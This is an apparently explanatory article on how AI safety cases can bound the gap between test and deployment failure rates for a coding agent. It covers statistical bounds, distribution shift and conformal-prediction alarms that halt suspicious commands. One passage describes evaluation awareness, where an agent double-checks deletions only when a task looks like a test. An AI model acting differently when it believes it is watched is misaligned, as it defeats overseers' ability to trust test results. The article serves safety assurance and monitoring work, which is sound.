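# How AI safety cases can quantify the gap between tests and deployment

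## What a safety case assumes when it relies on a test

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Operators of nuclear plants, railways and oil platforms have long written safety cases for British regulators, and AI developers have begun to write them for their models. Much of the evidence usually comes from tests done outside that setting. For example, engineers test a car's brakes on a closed track, and AI developers test a language model in a sandbox (a sealed-off copy of a computer system). Anyone who relies on such a test assumes something about how its result applies to the stated setting.

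A safety case is defined for a particular setting. The best-known definition, which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) quotes from a Ministry of Defence standard, requires a system to be safe "for a given application in a given environment". For AI models, *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) names four components: objectives, arguments, evidence and the scope within which the case holds. Its sample objective is to keep the annual chance of an event that kills at least a thousand people below one in ten million. The system counts as unsafe until the developer argues convincingly that it meets the objective.

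### Where the practice came from

Safety cases developed mostly in response to accidents. After a reactor at Windscale in north-west England caught fire in 1957, Parliament passed the Nuclear Installations Act 1959, revised in 1965, which set up licensing and required operators to produce a safety case. Sujan, Habli and colleagues (2016), in *Should healthcare providers do safety cases*, describe a similar history on the railways. The King's Cross escalator fire of 1987 and the Clapham crash of 1988 led to public inquiries and then, as the government privatised the network, to the Railways (Safety Case) Regulations 1994.

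Early nuclear safety cases were narratives about a design and the reasons for it. Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, dates the modern form to the late 1970s, when Britain was considering an American reactor whose shutdown system relied on computers. Engineers had no good way to fit computers into the narrative, so they required an explicit argument for why the evidence was enough.

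Makers of civil flight software follow guidelines called DO-178C rather than write safety cases. The guidelines list 71 objectives but don't state the argument that meeting them makes the software safe, and a safety case is one permitted way to justify departing from them. Air traffic services on the ground do use safety cases, and so does British military aviation, the source of the best-known warning about them. *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) recounts how leaking fuel met an exposed hot pipe on an RAF Nimrod over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) recalls that the official review of the loss showed how a safety case can become paperwork that does little for safety. There is also no good evidence that safety cases work better than rival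 methods. Sujan and colleagues found that industries adopted them because spelling out the reasoning seemed plainly better than leaving it implicit.

### Claims, arguments, evidence and defeaters

A claim is a true-or-false statement about the system. Evidence is the material offered to support it, such as test results, design analyses or records of past use. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, describe the argument as a bridge from the evidence to the claim. In a large case, lower claims, each with its own evidence, support a higher one.

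For example, a company might let a coding agent, which is a language model, edit its code and run commands on its machines. The agent's developer worries that it will run a destructive command, one that deletes or overwrites data the agent had no reason to touch. The safety case's top claim might be that the agent can safely work in customers' systems without a person approving each command. One supporting claim is that destructive commands will be rare, and the evidence for it is a run of 10,000 test tasks with no such command.

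A defeater is a stated reason why a claim might be false or its evidence might not support it. Rushby compares a defeater in an argument to a hazard in a system. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the claim that a small drone can fly safely in current wind conditions. The defeater is that there might be unexpected wind shear or turbulence higher up, and it is written as an "unless" clause.

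In *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024) describe how a reviewer can attach a doubt, called a defeater, to any claim, step of argument or piece of evidence in a safety case. Until someone investigates, that part and everything resting on it count as unsupported. If the investigation refutes the defeater, the case stands, and the exchange stays on file for later reviewers. If it sustains the defeater, the developer must change the case and perhaps the system, or openly accept the flaw as a tolerably small residual risk. A case with an open defeater can still succeed, and *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) treats the defeater as a pointer to where the case needs more evidence or argument.

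### Two claims that sound alike

Even if an agent ran no destructive command in 10,000 tests in the developer's sandbox, such commands may not be rare once it is deployed on customers' machines. The transfer argument is the part of a safety case that explains why the test results should hold in deployment, and developers often leave it unstated.

Rushby, in *Indefeasible Assurance*, requires the lower claims in each reasoning step to entail the higher one, because otherwise there is room for a defeater between them. On this view, testing supports the claim "adequately tested" but not the claim "fault free". *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) records a related objection from outside reviewers that the evaluations covered specific tasks, while the safety case made a broader claim.

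The gap between tests and deployment was smaller in older industries. Lee and colleagues point out that classical safety cases relied on predictability, with the same inputs producing the same outputs and engineers who understood the components. A language model's behaviour varies with the prompt and the surrounding software, and users can give it whatever tasks they like. AI developers also rely more on late tests, if *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) is right that their safety cases tend to justify deployment after development is over, whereas established practice builds the argument throughout development. *Institutional Red-Teaming* (2026) takes an extremely cautious position. Its safety case template for systems of several AI agents carries over none of the original numbers, only the test procedure, which the developer must rerun in each new deployment.

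Some notation shows what the transfer argument has to cover. Call each thing the agent may face a situation, x: here, a request together with the code it concerns. The test distribution P gives the probability of each situation in the tests, and the deployment distribution Q gives its probability in real use. Let f(x) be the chance that the agent fails in situation x in the test set-up, and g(x) the chance that it fails in the same situation once deployed. Averaging over situations gives the two failure rates:

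T = Σ P(x) f(x) in the tests

D = Σ Q(x) g(x) in deployment

The developer observes neither. What the developer has is M, the number of recorded failures divided by the number of tests, which is 0 in 10,000 here. The gap is the difference between D and M, and it splits exactly into three pieces:

D − M = (T − M) + Σ (Q(x) − P(x)) f(x) + Σ Q(x) (g(x) − f(x))

T − M is the difference between the agent's true failure rate in tests and the recorded rate. The middle sum arises because situations occur in different proportions in tests and deployment, and the last sum because the same situation can end differently in each. A transfer argument has to put a limit on the total of all three terms.

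### What 10,000 clean tests support

Statistics gives a firm answer about T, provided the grading is perfect. Suppose the agent fails each test with probability p, independently of the others. It passes one test with probability 1 − p and n tests in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. The higher p is, the less likely a clean run becomes, so one can look for the value at which a clean run has only a 5% chance:

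(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, derive this exact form for small drug trials. Taking logarithms gives an approximation that is easier to remember. The left side becomes n ln(1 − p), which is close to −np when p is small, and ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so p is about 3/n. Hanley and Lippman-Hand published this "rule of three" in 1983, and Eypasch and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged surgeons to use it when reporting series of operations with no complications.

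For n = 10,000, the 95% upper confidence bound is therefore about 3 in 10,000. If the true failure rate were higher, 10,000 tests would produce no failures less than 5% of the time. The 95% describes the method's reliability, not the probability that this agent's failure rate is below the bound, which would also depend on how likely each failure rate was before the tests. For 99% confidence, the bound rises to about 4.6 in 10,000. Even 3 in 10,000 may not be small. If customers give the agent 50,000 tasks a week, a failure rate at the bound would mean an average of 15 destructive commands a week.

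The p in this derivation is T. The derivation doesn't include Q or g, so the bound holds only for the test distribution in the test set-up.

The bound also assumes that the tests are independent. If the 10,000 tasks are 500 templates with 20 rewordings each, and the rewordings of a template always pass or fail together, then the developer effectively has 500 tests and a bound of 6 in 1,000. Reusing old tests is worse. Once a developer has fixed the agent's failures on a set of tasks, a run without failures on the same set shows mainly that the fixes worked on those tasks.

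### Five sources of error

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) treats every safety evaluation as an inference from test to deployment, with three conditions: enough trials, test inputs that represent deployment, and robustness that extends beyond the particular items tested. For a transfer argument, it helps to divide these conditions further, because different problems have different remedies. The inference from the coding agent's 10,000 clean tests can fail in five ways.

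The simplest reason an agent might pass every test and then fail in deployment is luck. An agent that fails 2 tests in 10,000 on average will get through 10,000 tests without a failure about one time in seven. The zero-failure bound accounts for this sampling error, and it tightens in proportion to the number of tests.

Input shift is a change in how often different situations occur, while the agent's behaviour in each one stays the same. Suppose the agent runs a destructive command once in 100,000 routine edits but once in 100 database migrations (jobs that move or restructure stored data). If migrations make up 10 of the 10,000 test tasks, the failure rate in tests is about 2 in 100,000, and the developer has a better than 80% chance of a clean run. Among customers, migrations are 5% of the work, so the failure rate is about 5 in 10,000. That is about 25 times higher than in tests, even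 though only about one task in twenty changed kind. It is also well above the bound of 3 in 10,000, which was correct for the tests. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) makes the general point that how far a distribution moves has no fixed relation to how much danger the move adds. The added danger depends on which situations become more common.

That example keeps the chance of failure in each situation fixed, but in deployment that chance can change too. The same paper notes that the relation between an input and its outcome can change while the distribution of inputs stays exactly the same. Say a customer regularly asks the agent to empty a temporary folder. In March this is harmless. In May someone at the company starts keeping backups in that folder, and in June the same request, answered with the same command, destroys them. The mix of requests has not changed, so in the notation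 above P and Q are the same, but g is different. Statisticians call a change in the inputs covariate shift and a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes concept shift. A developer who knows the new mix of tasks can reweight old test results to correct for covariate shift, but reweighting will not reveal that a once harmless command now does damage. The distinction depends partly on what the developer records. If the location of the backups had counted as part of the situation, the change in June would have been covariate shift.

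An agent's own actions can also cause a shift between testing and deployment. For example, an agent may have to work in July on code it wrote in April, so the situations it meets depend on what it did earlier. A set of separate one-off tasks doesn't include such situations.

Poor environment fidelity means that the test set-up does not match the deployed one in its tools, software, physics, prompts or safeguards. For example, the sandbox database might answer instantly, while a customer's database sometimes times out, causing the agent to rerun its script and overwrite the records it has just written. The request and the code are the same in both places, so the error again lies in the difference between g and f, this time from the first day of deployment. The problem is harder for robots and vehicles. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) says that ordinary simulation misses rare physical events,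 the real dynamics of motors and other actuators, and the way people respond, and therefore calls for statistical or formal links between claims about a simulator and claims about the world.

The agent may recognise that it is being tested. Test repositories tend to have invented company names, short histories and no comments from colleagues, and a capable model can notice this. Such recognition is called evaluation awareness, and it biases the result only if it changes the model's behaviour, for example if the agent double-checks every deletion when the task looks like a test but skips the check when the task looks real. Adding tasks with the same invented companies repeats the same cue. According to Kaur, if the model adopts a single policy once it infers that it is under test, all the results depend on that one choice and together can carry no more information than the choice does.

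Finally, measurement error comes from the grader, the script or second model that decides whether a test run counts as a failure. Medicine has the same problem with side effects, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises reviewers who see a report of zero events to ask how thorough the detection methods were. If the grader catches a known share s of failures, whatever their kind, recorded failures occur at the rate sT. The zero-failure bound then applies to sT, and the bound on T becomes 3/(sn). For a grader that catches 60% of failures, a bound of 3 in 10,000 becomes 5 in 10,000. Often, though, a grader misses one kind of failure every time. A script that only compares the finished code with the expected code can't detect that the agent deleted a folder elsewhere on the machine. For failures of that kind, s is zero, so zero recorded failures gives no bound on their rate.

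More testing of the same kind reduces only the sampling error. Suppose the developer of the agent with the migration problem runs 100,000 tasks instead of 10,000, in the same proportions. About two failures should appear, which would put the 95% bound at roughly 6 in 100,000. That is a tighter and better-founded estimate of the sandbox failure rate, but the rate among customers is still eight times higher. The developer would do better to spend the money on using tasks drawn from customers' work, giving the sandbox realistic delays and permissions, removing the signs that mark a task as a test, or having people reread a sample of the runs that the grader passed.

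## Bounds from the distance between test and deployment inputs

The coding agent had no failures in 10,000 tests, so its failure rate in tests, T, is below about 0.0003 with 95% confidence. If the developer also knows how much customers' tasks differ from the test tasks, several theorems give an upper limit on D, the failure rate in deployment. Most of them cover only input shift, where the agent's chance of failing in situation x, f(x), is the same in deployment as in tests, so D = Σ Q(x) f(x).

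### Adding the total variation distance

The total variation distance between two distributions, V, is the largest possible difference between an event's probabilities under the two. In the earlier example, database migrations made up 0.1% of the test tasks and 5% of customers' work. If the tasks are otherwise alike, the event whose probability differs most is that a task is a migration, so V is 0.05 − 0.001 = 0.049.

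The difference between the two failure rates is

D − T = Σ (Q(x) − P(x)) f(x)

Since f(x) lies between 0 and 1, the sum is largest when the agent always fails in the situations that are more common in deployment and never fails in the others. The sum then equals V, which gives

D ≤ T + V

Tian (2024), in *Lecture 2*, derives the bound in this form. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, use a distance twice as large, so their bound is looser. Both versions add a term for how much the right answer to the same input changes between test and deployment. Ben-David and colleagues expect this term to be small in practice, but it may not be small for an agent, as in the example of the customer who began keeping backups in a temporary folder.

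With a V of 0.05, the bound on D is about 0.05, or 2,500 destructive commands in a week of 50,000 tasks. Almost all of that bound comes from V, so even ten million clean tests would leave it at 0.05. To bound D below 0.0003 this way, the developer would have to show that fewer than 3 tasks in 10,000 had changed kind. Any bound that adds a distance to the test result has this problem when failures are rare.

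No proof can give a tighter bound from T and V alone, because the bound must hold for an agent that fails every migration. That agent has a T of 0.001 and a D of 0.05, which is exactly T + V.

### Multiplying by the density ratio

The density ratio w(x) = Q(x)/P(x) is how many times more likely a situation is in deployment than in the tests. If it never exceeds some number W, then

D = Σ P(x) w(x) f(x) ≤ W × T

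With a W of 10, the bound on D is 0.003, or 150 destructive commands a week. That is still a lot, but ten times as many clean tests would make the bound ten times lower.

W also limits how small a subsample of the tests deployment could resemble. *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift* (2020) estimates worst-case risk as the average loss on the worst subsample of a given size. If the ratio is at most 10, deployment can at worst resemble the worst tenth of the tests. If an agent fails 3 of 10,000 tests and all three failures are in that tenth, its failure rate there is 3 in 1,000.

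The ratio bound fails if deployment contains situations that the tests never include. If the developer had tested no migrations, P(x) would be zero for them, so the ratio would be infinite and the bound would be uninformative. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) reports a robot experiment that shows the effect of leaving situations out. The experimenters built a warning system meant to miss about 5% of unsafe runs, then changed how often the robot started in the upper half of a room. When a quarter or half of the collected runs had started there, the miss rate stayed near 5% whatever the new mix, but when none had, it rose as those starts became more common.

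A developer who can estimate the untested share of deployment tasks, u, can assume the worst outcome on every untested task and use D ≤ W × T + u. If 1% of tasks are untested, the bound rises from 0.003 to 0.013. It may be simpler to block the agent from those tasks, which removes them from Q.

The limit on the ratio only has to hold for inputs on which the agent can fail. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) uses a version of this to forecast the worst outcome among many runs. If extreme outcomes are at most ρ times as likely in deployment as in testing, the forecast is made as if there were ρ times as many runs.

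### The square-root bound

Sometimes a few situations are thousands of times more common in deployment, and W is too large to be useful even though most of the work has hardly changed. The chi-square divergence, χ², averages over situations instead of taking the largest ratio:

χ² = Σ P(x) w(x)² − 1

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the average of a product by the square roots of the two average squares. Applied to w and f, and using the fact that f(x)² is never larger than f(x), it gives

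D = Σ P(x) w(x) f(x) ≤ √(Σ P(x) w(x)²) × √(Σ P(x) f(x)²) ≤ √((1 + χ²) × T)

*Smoothed Analysis of Learning from Positive Samples* (2025) proves the same inequality for the probability of any event. Like the ratio bound, this inequality requires every deployment situation to have some chance of appearing in the tests. The table shows the three bounds with T = 0.0003, first for round figures and then for the shift in migrations.

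| What the developer knows | Bound on D | Round figures | Migration shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation distance, V | T + V | V = 0.05 gives 0.05 | V = 0.049 gives 0.049 |
| Chi-square divergence, χ² | √((1 + χ²) × T) | χ² = 3 gives 0.035 | χ² = 2.4 gives 0.032 |
| Largest density ratio, W | W × T | W = 10 gives 0.003 | W = 50 gives 0.015 |

The round figures belong to three different shifts. (A shift with a V of 0.05 and a W of 10 can't have a χ² above 0.5.) The last column describes a single shift, under which the agent's actual failure rate is about 0.0005, so even the best of the three bounds is 30 times too high.

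The square root means that many more tests are needed when failures are rare, because halving the bound takes four times as many tests. To show that D is below 0.0003, the developer needs 100,000 clean tests if W is 10, but about 130 million if χ² is 3 and W has no limit.

### The worst case over a ball of distributions

A developer may not know Q but may be willing to assume that it lies within some distance of P. The set of all distributions within that distance is called a ball around P, and distributionally robust optimisation studies the worst result over the ball. Much of this work is about training. *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2018) trains models to minimise the worst-case loss, which improves performance on hard inputs but sacrifices some average performance.

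A safety case needs the worst case for a model that already exists. *Robust Validation* (2020) finds the worst case for prediction thresholds by reducing the search over distributions to a problem with one unknown, and the same reduction works for a failure rate. An adversary choosing Q does the most harm by shifting probability from runs that succeed to runs that fail. For a chi-square ball of radius 3, the worst failure rate is T + √(3T(1 − T)), or 0.030, which is a slightly tighter bound than the 0.035 in the table.

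In *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions*, Weber, Li and colleagues (2022) derive a limit of this kind from the Hellinger distance, which compares the square roots of probabilities and runs from 0 to 1. Most earlier certificates required smooth models and had scaled only to small datasets such as MNIST's handwritten digits. Their certificate treats the model as a black box and works on ImageNet, a standard collection of over a million photographs. It can also cover changes in the outcome for a given input, because the distance is measured between joint distributions of inputs and outcomes.

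But part of the certificate is additive, so a model with no test errors still gets a bound of ρ²(2 − ρ²), where ρ is the Hellinger distance. For the migration shift, that bound is 0.037. Another weakness of all these methods is that test results can't show that deployment will stay within the radius.

### The domain adaptation bound

Ben-David and colleagues had a more practical complaint about total variation distance: nobody can estimate it accurately from finite samples of arbitrary distributions. They were studying classifiers, such as a spam filter trained on one group's email and then used on another's. Their solution was to ignore most events and compare the two settings only on events of the form "these two classifiers disagree", where both classifiers come from a fixed class. Call twice the largest such difference in probability d. The bound is

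error in deployment ≤ error in tests + d/2 + λ

where λ is the lowest total error, over the two settings, that any single classifier in the class achieves.

The proof compares the classifier in use, h, with the best joint classifier, h*. In deployment, the error rate of h is at most the error rate of h* plus the rate at which the two disagree. That disagreement rate is at most d/2 higher in deployment than in the tests. In the tests, the two can disagree only when one of them is wrong, so they disagree there at most as often as the sum of their test error rates. The test and deployment error rates of h* add up to λ.

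The distance d can be measured without labels, but *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) notes that quantifying λ usually takes some labelled data from the target setting. *A review of domain adaptation without target labels* (2019) points out that if λ is large, the classifier is not guaranteed to do well in that setting.

For the coding agent, the bound has the same defect as T + V, but it adds two quantities instead of one. Estimating d from samples adds a third, which depends on the complexity of the class of classifiers. For a very simple class (a VC dimension of 10) and 10,000 unlabelled examples from each setting, this third quantity is about 0.57 at 95% confidence. The theorem explains when a classifier can adapt to new data, but it can't certify a failure rate of a few in 10,000.

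### Reweighting the test results

A developer who knows the density ratios can also estimate D directly. Each test counts w(x) times, so a failure on a task that is 50 times more common in deployment counts as 50 failures:

estimate of D = (1/n) Σ w(xᵢ) yᵢ, where yᵢ is 1 if test i failed and 0 if it passed

Statisticians call this importance weighting. It is right on average if input shift is the only change and the tests cover everything in deployment.

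The cost is precision, because a few heavily weighted tests can dominate the result. If outcomes vary equally in all situations, with variance σ², the weighted average has variance σ² Σwᵢ²/(Σwᵢ)². An ordinary average of m tests has variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective sample size:

m = (Σwᵢ)² / Σwᵢ² ≈ n / (1 + χ²)

The last step holds because the weights average 1 over the test distribution and their squares average 1 + χ². *Delays in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives this identity in terms of the closely related Rényi divergence. With a χ² of 3, 10,000 tests have an effective sample size of 2,500, and under the migration shift they have one of about 2,900.

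Even the effective sample size is too generous when failures are rare. An effective sample of 2,900 clean tests gives a bound of about 0.001. But only 10 of the tests were migrations, and 10 clean tests are compatible with a failure rate of up to 26% on migrations. Since migrations make up 5% of customers' work, the developer can rule out only values of D above about 0.013. The formula goes wrong because it assumes that outcomes vary equally across all tasks, whereas this agent's failures are concentrated in the tasks it was hardly tested on. The weighted estimate doesn't help either, because with no recorded failures it is zero whatever the weights.

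### Why distances are hard to estimate for text and agents

So far the example has had two kinds of task in known proportions. Real requests are text, and almost every long request is unique. Comparing two samples of customers' requests from the same week by exact wording would therefore put them at nearly the maximum distance from each other.

One alternative is to train a classifier to tell test tasks from real ones. If it succeeds, the distributions differ. But a classifier can only give a lower bound on the distance, and every bound above needs an upper bound. When V is 0.05, the best possible classifier, given equal numbers of each kind of task, is right 52.5% of the time, which is easy to mistake for guessing. If the agent can always tell a test from real use, V is 1 and all of these bounds are vacuous.

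Researchers therefore use proxies. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) measured how a million real chatbot queries varied between periods, user groups and places. One of their measures, MAUVE, scores the similarity of two sets of text from 0 to 1. Random samples of the queries scored 0.96 against each other, while the average score was 0.54 between periods, 0.61 between user groups and 0.05 between places.

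They also fine-tuned small language models on one set of prompts and had GPT-4o judge each against a model fine-tuned on prompts like those in the evaluation. Models trained on earlier prompts lost 44% of comparisons and won 37%. Models trained on another user group lost 88%, as did models trained on another place. By MAUVE, prompts from different user groups were the most alike, yet models trained on another user group lost as often as models trained on another place, where the prompts had almost nothing in common. These percentages are relative to a better-matched model and are not failure rates, but they suggest that a small measured distance is poor evidence of a small loss in performance. There is also no theorem that converts a MAUVE score into a limit on D.

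The problem is worse for long agent sessions, because the density ratio of a session is the product of the ratios at each step. If every step is 1.1 times more likely in deployment than in testing, a session of 50 steps is about 117 times more likely. The agent's actions also determine which situations come next. *Audited Selective Verification for Risk-Controlled N-1 Thermal Contingency Screening under Deployment Shift* (2026) studies this problem in power grids, where a controller shapes the operating conditions in which it must then judge which contingencies it can safely skip. Reweighting old data would require the ratio of new to old conditions, which the operator doesn't know. The paper proposes auditing a fresh sample from deployment instead of modeling the shift.

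### Coarse strata as a workaround

A developer can avoid comparing whole texts by sorting tasks into strata, for example by task type, session length and the tools the agent may use. The tests give a failure rate Tₖ for each stratum, customers' logs give its share of deployment Qₖ, and

D ≈ Σ Qₖ Tₖ

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) weights the failure rate for each category of harmful request by how common that category is in the real world. Before weighting, models looked uniformly safe because they refused at broadly similar rates across the categories, but a 1% failure rate leads to far more failures in a common category than in a rare one.

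The developer can also use strata to decide where to test. If 3,000 of the 10,000 test tasks had been migrations, about 30 would have failed. Multiplying that 1% failure rate by migrations' 5% share of the work gives 0.0005, which is migrations' true contribution to D.

The method assumes that the average failure rate within each stratum is the same in tests and deployment. This holds if the agent is equally likely to fail on every task in the stratum, or if the stratum's mix of tasks hasn't changed. Neither condition is safe to assume. For example, the test migrations might only rename columns, while half of the customers' migrations merge tables.

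Finer strata make the assumption more plausible but leave fewer tests in each. Five task types, four session lengths and three sets of tools make 60 strata, or about 167 tests in each if the developer divides 10,000 evenly. If none of the tests in a stratum fail, the developer can bound its failure rate only at 1.8%, and a customer whose work all falls in that stratum can't rely on a lower bound.

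### Accuracy on the line

These bounds are so loose that some researchers looked for regularities in how models behave under shift. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, mostly image classifiers, and plotted each model's accuracy on data like its training data against its accuracy on shifted data. With suitably rescaled axes, the points often fell almost exactly on a straight line. For ImageNet and a later recreation of its test set, the line explained 99.6% of the variation among 219 models. Accuracy usually dropped on the shifted data, but by a predictable amount, a regularity that distance bounds do not imply.

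Fitting the line that relates test accuracy to accuracy in a new setting requires labelled data from that setting. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) reported that when accuracy follows a line, the rate at which pairs of neural networks agree tends to follow the same line. The paper did not claim that this pattern is universal. Measuring agreement needs no labels, so a developer can fit the line to agreement rates and use it to predict a model's accuracy in the new setting from its known test accuracy. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) extended the method to large pretrained models.

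Accuracy after a shift does not always rise in line with test accuracy. Miller and colleagues already reported an exception for tissue slides from a new hospital, where models that were 95% accurate on familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%. In *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024), mislabelled training data combined with misleading cues reversed the slope, so models that did better in tests did worse after the shift. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (2025) that the linear pattern is common partly because most benchmarks leave out the shifts that would break it.

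Averages can also hide subsets of the deployment data on which models that do better in testing tend to do worse. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied chest X-ray classifiers. The correlation between the classifiers' accuracy at familiar hospitals and their accuracy at a new one was 0.86 overall, but −0.60 on a subset of about three quarters of the new hospital's images. They found a similar reversal in about half of a dataset of online comments, using language models from BERT to GPT-2. An algorithm picked these subsets to make the correlation as low as possible, so they aren't typical samples. But the reversal also held for models that weren't used to select the subsets, and it could matter a great deal to a customer whose work resembles one of them.

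### Tests on language models

Results for more recent language models are mixed. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two families of open models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, then tested them on seven other datasets. One OPT model scored 86.0% on one of these and 49.7%, about chance, on another. After removing the effect of accuracy on the original task, the researchers found no consistent relation between success on one shifted dataset and success on another. Passing one shifted test is therefore weak evidence about the next. This doesn't refute accuracy on the line, which relies on the original-task accuracy whose effect they had removed.

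Public tests of agents can also be a poor guide to their results on hidden tests. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2026) reports on a contest in which 149 teams built agents for industrial maintenance. For planning, the correlation between public and hidden rankings was 0.69 across 20 entries, although hidden scores averaged 11.3 points lower. For carrying out tasks, it was −0.13 across 13 entries, too few to tell a weak relation from none. Small samples have also given misleading results about safety tests. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) found an apparent trade-off between two agent-safety benchmarks, with a correlation of −0.64 across seven models, but the correlation was +0.02 across 18 models.

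Agreement between models has predicted accuracy better in narrow tasks. In *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026), three language models inferred people's ethnicity from their names in eight settings, and ranking the settings by agreement gave almost the same order as ranking them by accuracy (a rank correlation of 0.98). *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (2026) found a correlation of 0.998 between accuracy on eye charts and agreement with the majority answer. On one chart, though, every symbol pointed right and the models were already inclined to answer "right", so they would have agreed even without reading it. Similarly, coding agents that all treat temporary folders as safe to empty would agree to empty one that held the customer's backups.

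Rare failures raise a more basic problem. The stretched axes that make the line straight put 100% accuracy at infinity, so an agent with no recorded failures has no position on the plot. Even if it had one, an error of one percentage point in the prediction would be more than 30 times the highest failure rate that the 10,000 failure-free tests allow.

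## Conformal prediction when deployment data differ from calibration data

A developer who can't prove that the coding agent almost never runs destructive commands can add an alarm that halts suspicious commands until a person has checked them. The safety case then has to state how often a destructive command will get past the alarm. Conformal prediction can provide that figure by using past cases to set a threshold that a new case will fall within with a guaranteed probability. Vladimir Vovk and colleagues pioneered the method in the 1990s, and statisticians mostly use it to put intervals around a model's predictions. It works for any model, but it assumes that new cases resemble past ones in a precise sense, and deployment often breaks that assumption.

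### How split conformal prediction sets a threshold

The usual version, split conformal prediction, keeps the cases that set the threshold separate from the data that trained the model. It has four steps:

1. Choose a score. Here a monitor, a second language model, rates each command from 0 (plainly destructive) to 100 (plainly harmless).
2. Collect a calibration set of n past cases that played no part in building the score. Suppose the developer has 999 commands that people have confirmed as destructive.
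3. Choose an error level α, the share of new cases that may fall outside the threshold.
4. Sort the calibration scores and use the kth smallest as the threshold, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

For an error level of 10%, k is 1,000 × 0.9 = 900. If the 900th smallest score is 37, the alarm halts every command that scores 37 or less and catches a new destructive command with at least 90% probability.

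*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) gives a short proof that relies on exchangeability, the assumption that the past and new cases could be reordered without changing their joint probability. If the new destructive command and the 999 old ones are exchangeable and no two scores tie, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000. It is at or below the 900th smallest old score exactly when it ranks among the 900 smallest of all 1,000, which has a probability of 900 in 1,000. For other values of n and α, rounding up adds at most 1/(n + 1) to the probability.

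The commands would be exchangeable if, say, all 1,000 were random draws from the same month of customers' work, but not if the developer had written the 999 by hand or an earlier version of the agent had produced them.

The proof doesn't depend on the quality of the monitor. A worse monitor causes more false alarms but doesn't make the alarm miss more destructive commands. If the monitor scored commands at random, the alarm would still halt 90% of destructive commands, but only by halting about 90% of all commands.

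In most studies the model predicts a number or a label, the score measures the prediction error, and the threshold gives a set of plausible answers, such as an interval. Coverage is the share of new cases whose scores fall within the threshold. For the alarm, coverage is the share of destructive commands it halts.

### What the 90% is an average over

The guarantee averages over all the calibration sets the developer might have collected, but the developer has only one. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) notes that the coverage of a threshold from a single calibration set follows a Beta distribution if the scores are continuous. For 999 cases and a 10% error level, the distribution is Beta(900, 100), with a mean of 90% and a standard deviation of 0.9 percentage points. About one calibration set in twenty would give a threshold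 that catches less than 88.4% of destructive commands. With 99 cases, about one in twenty would give a threshold that catches less than about 85%.

A developer who wants 95% confidence in the threshold in use can raise it. Lindemann and colleagues give one formula, which adds √(ln(1/β)/(2n)) to the target, where β is the accepted chance of having drawn an unlucky calibration set. With β at 5% and 999 cases, this adds 3.9 percentage points, so the threshold becomes the 939th smallest score. An exact calculation from the Beta distribution gives a lower threshold, at about the 916th smallest score.

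The average also covers all kinds of cases. If database migrations make up 5% of destructive commands, the alarm could miss every destructive migration and still catch more than 90% of destructive commands overall. *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (Bairaktari, Wu and Wu, 2025) points out that useful thresholds with a guarantee for every individual input are generally impossible. Guarantees are possible for groups of inputs, and the older approach sets a separate threshold for each of several groups that don't overlap, such as task types. The paper's method handles overlapping groups, with an error that shrinks with the square root of the average number of cases per group.

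A guarantee for each group also protects against changes in the mix of groups. If the alarm catches 90% of destructive commands in every task type, it still catches 90% overall when the mix of task types changes. This protection fails if the cases within a type change, as does reweighting test results by coarse strata.

### From missed cases to the size of the loss

Some misses do more harm than others. An alarm that stops a session after the agent deletes one file is much better than one that stops it after the agent deletes a thousand. Conformal risk control extends the method from the miss rate to the average of any loss that has a known maximum and never grows as the threshold becomes more cautious.

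Suppose the loss in a session is the share of the customer's data that the agent destroys before the alarm halts it, so it lies between 0 and 1. The developer replays n recorded sessions to find what each would have lost at every possible threshold λ. The method then picks the least cautious λ for which

(L₁(λ) + … + Lₙ(λ) + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

The added 1 stands for the worst possible loss in the new session. For 999 past sessions and an α of 1%, the losses at the chosen threshold can total at most 9.

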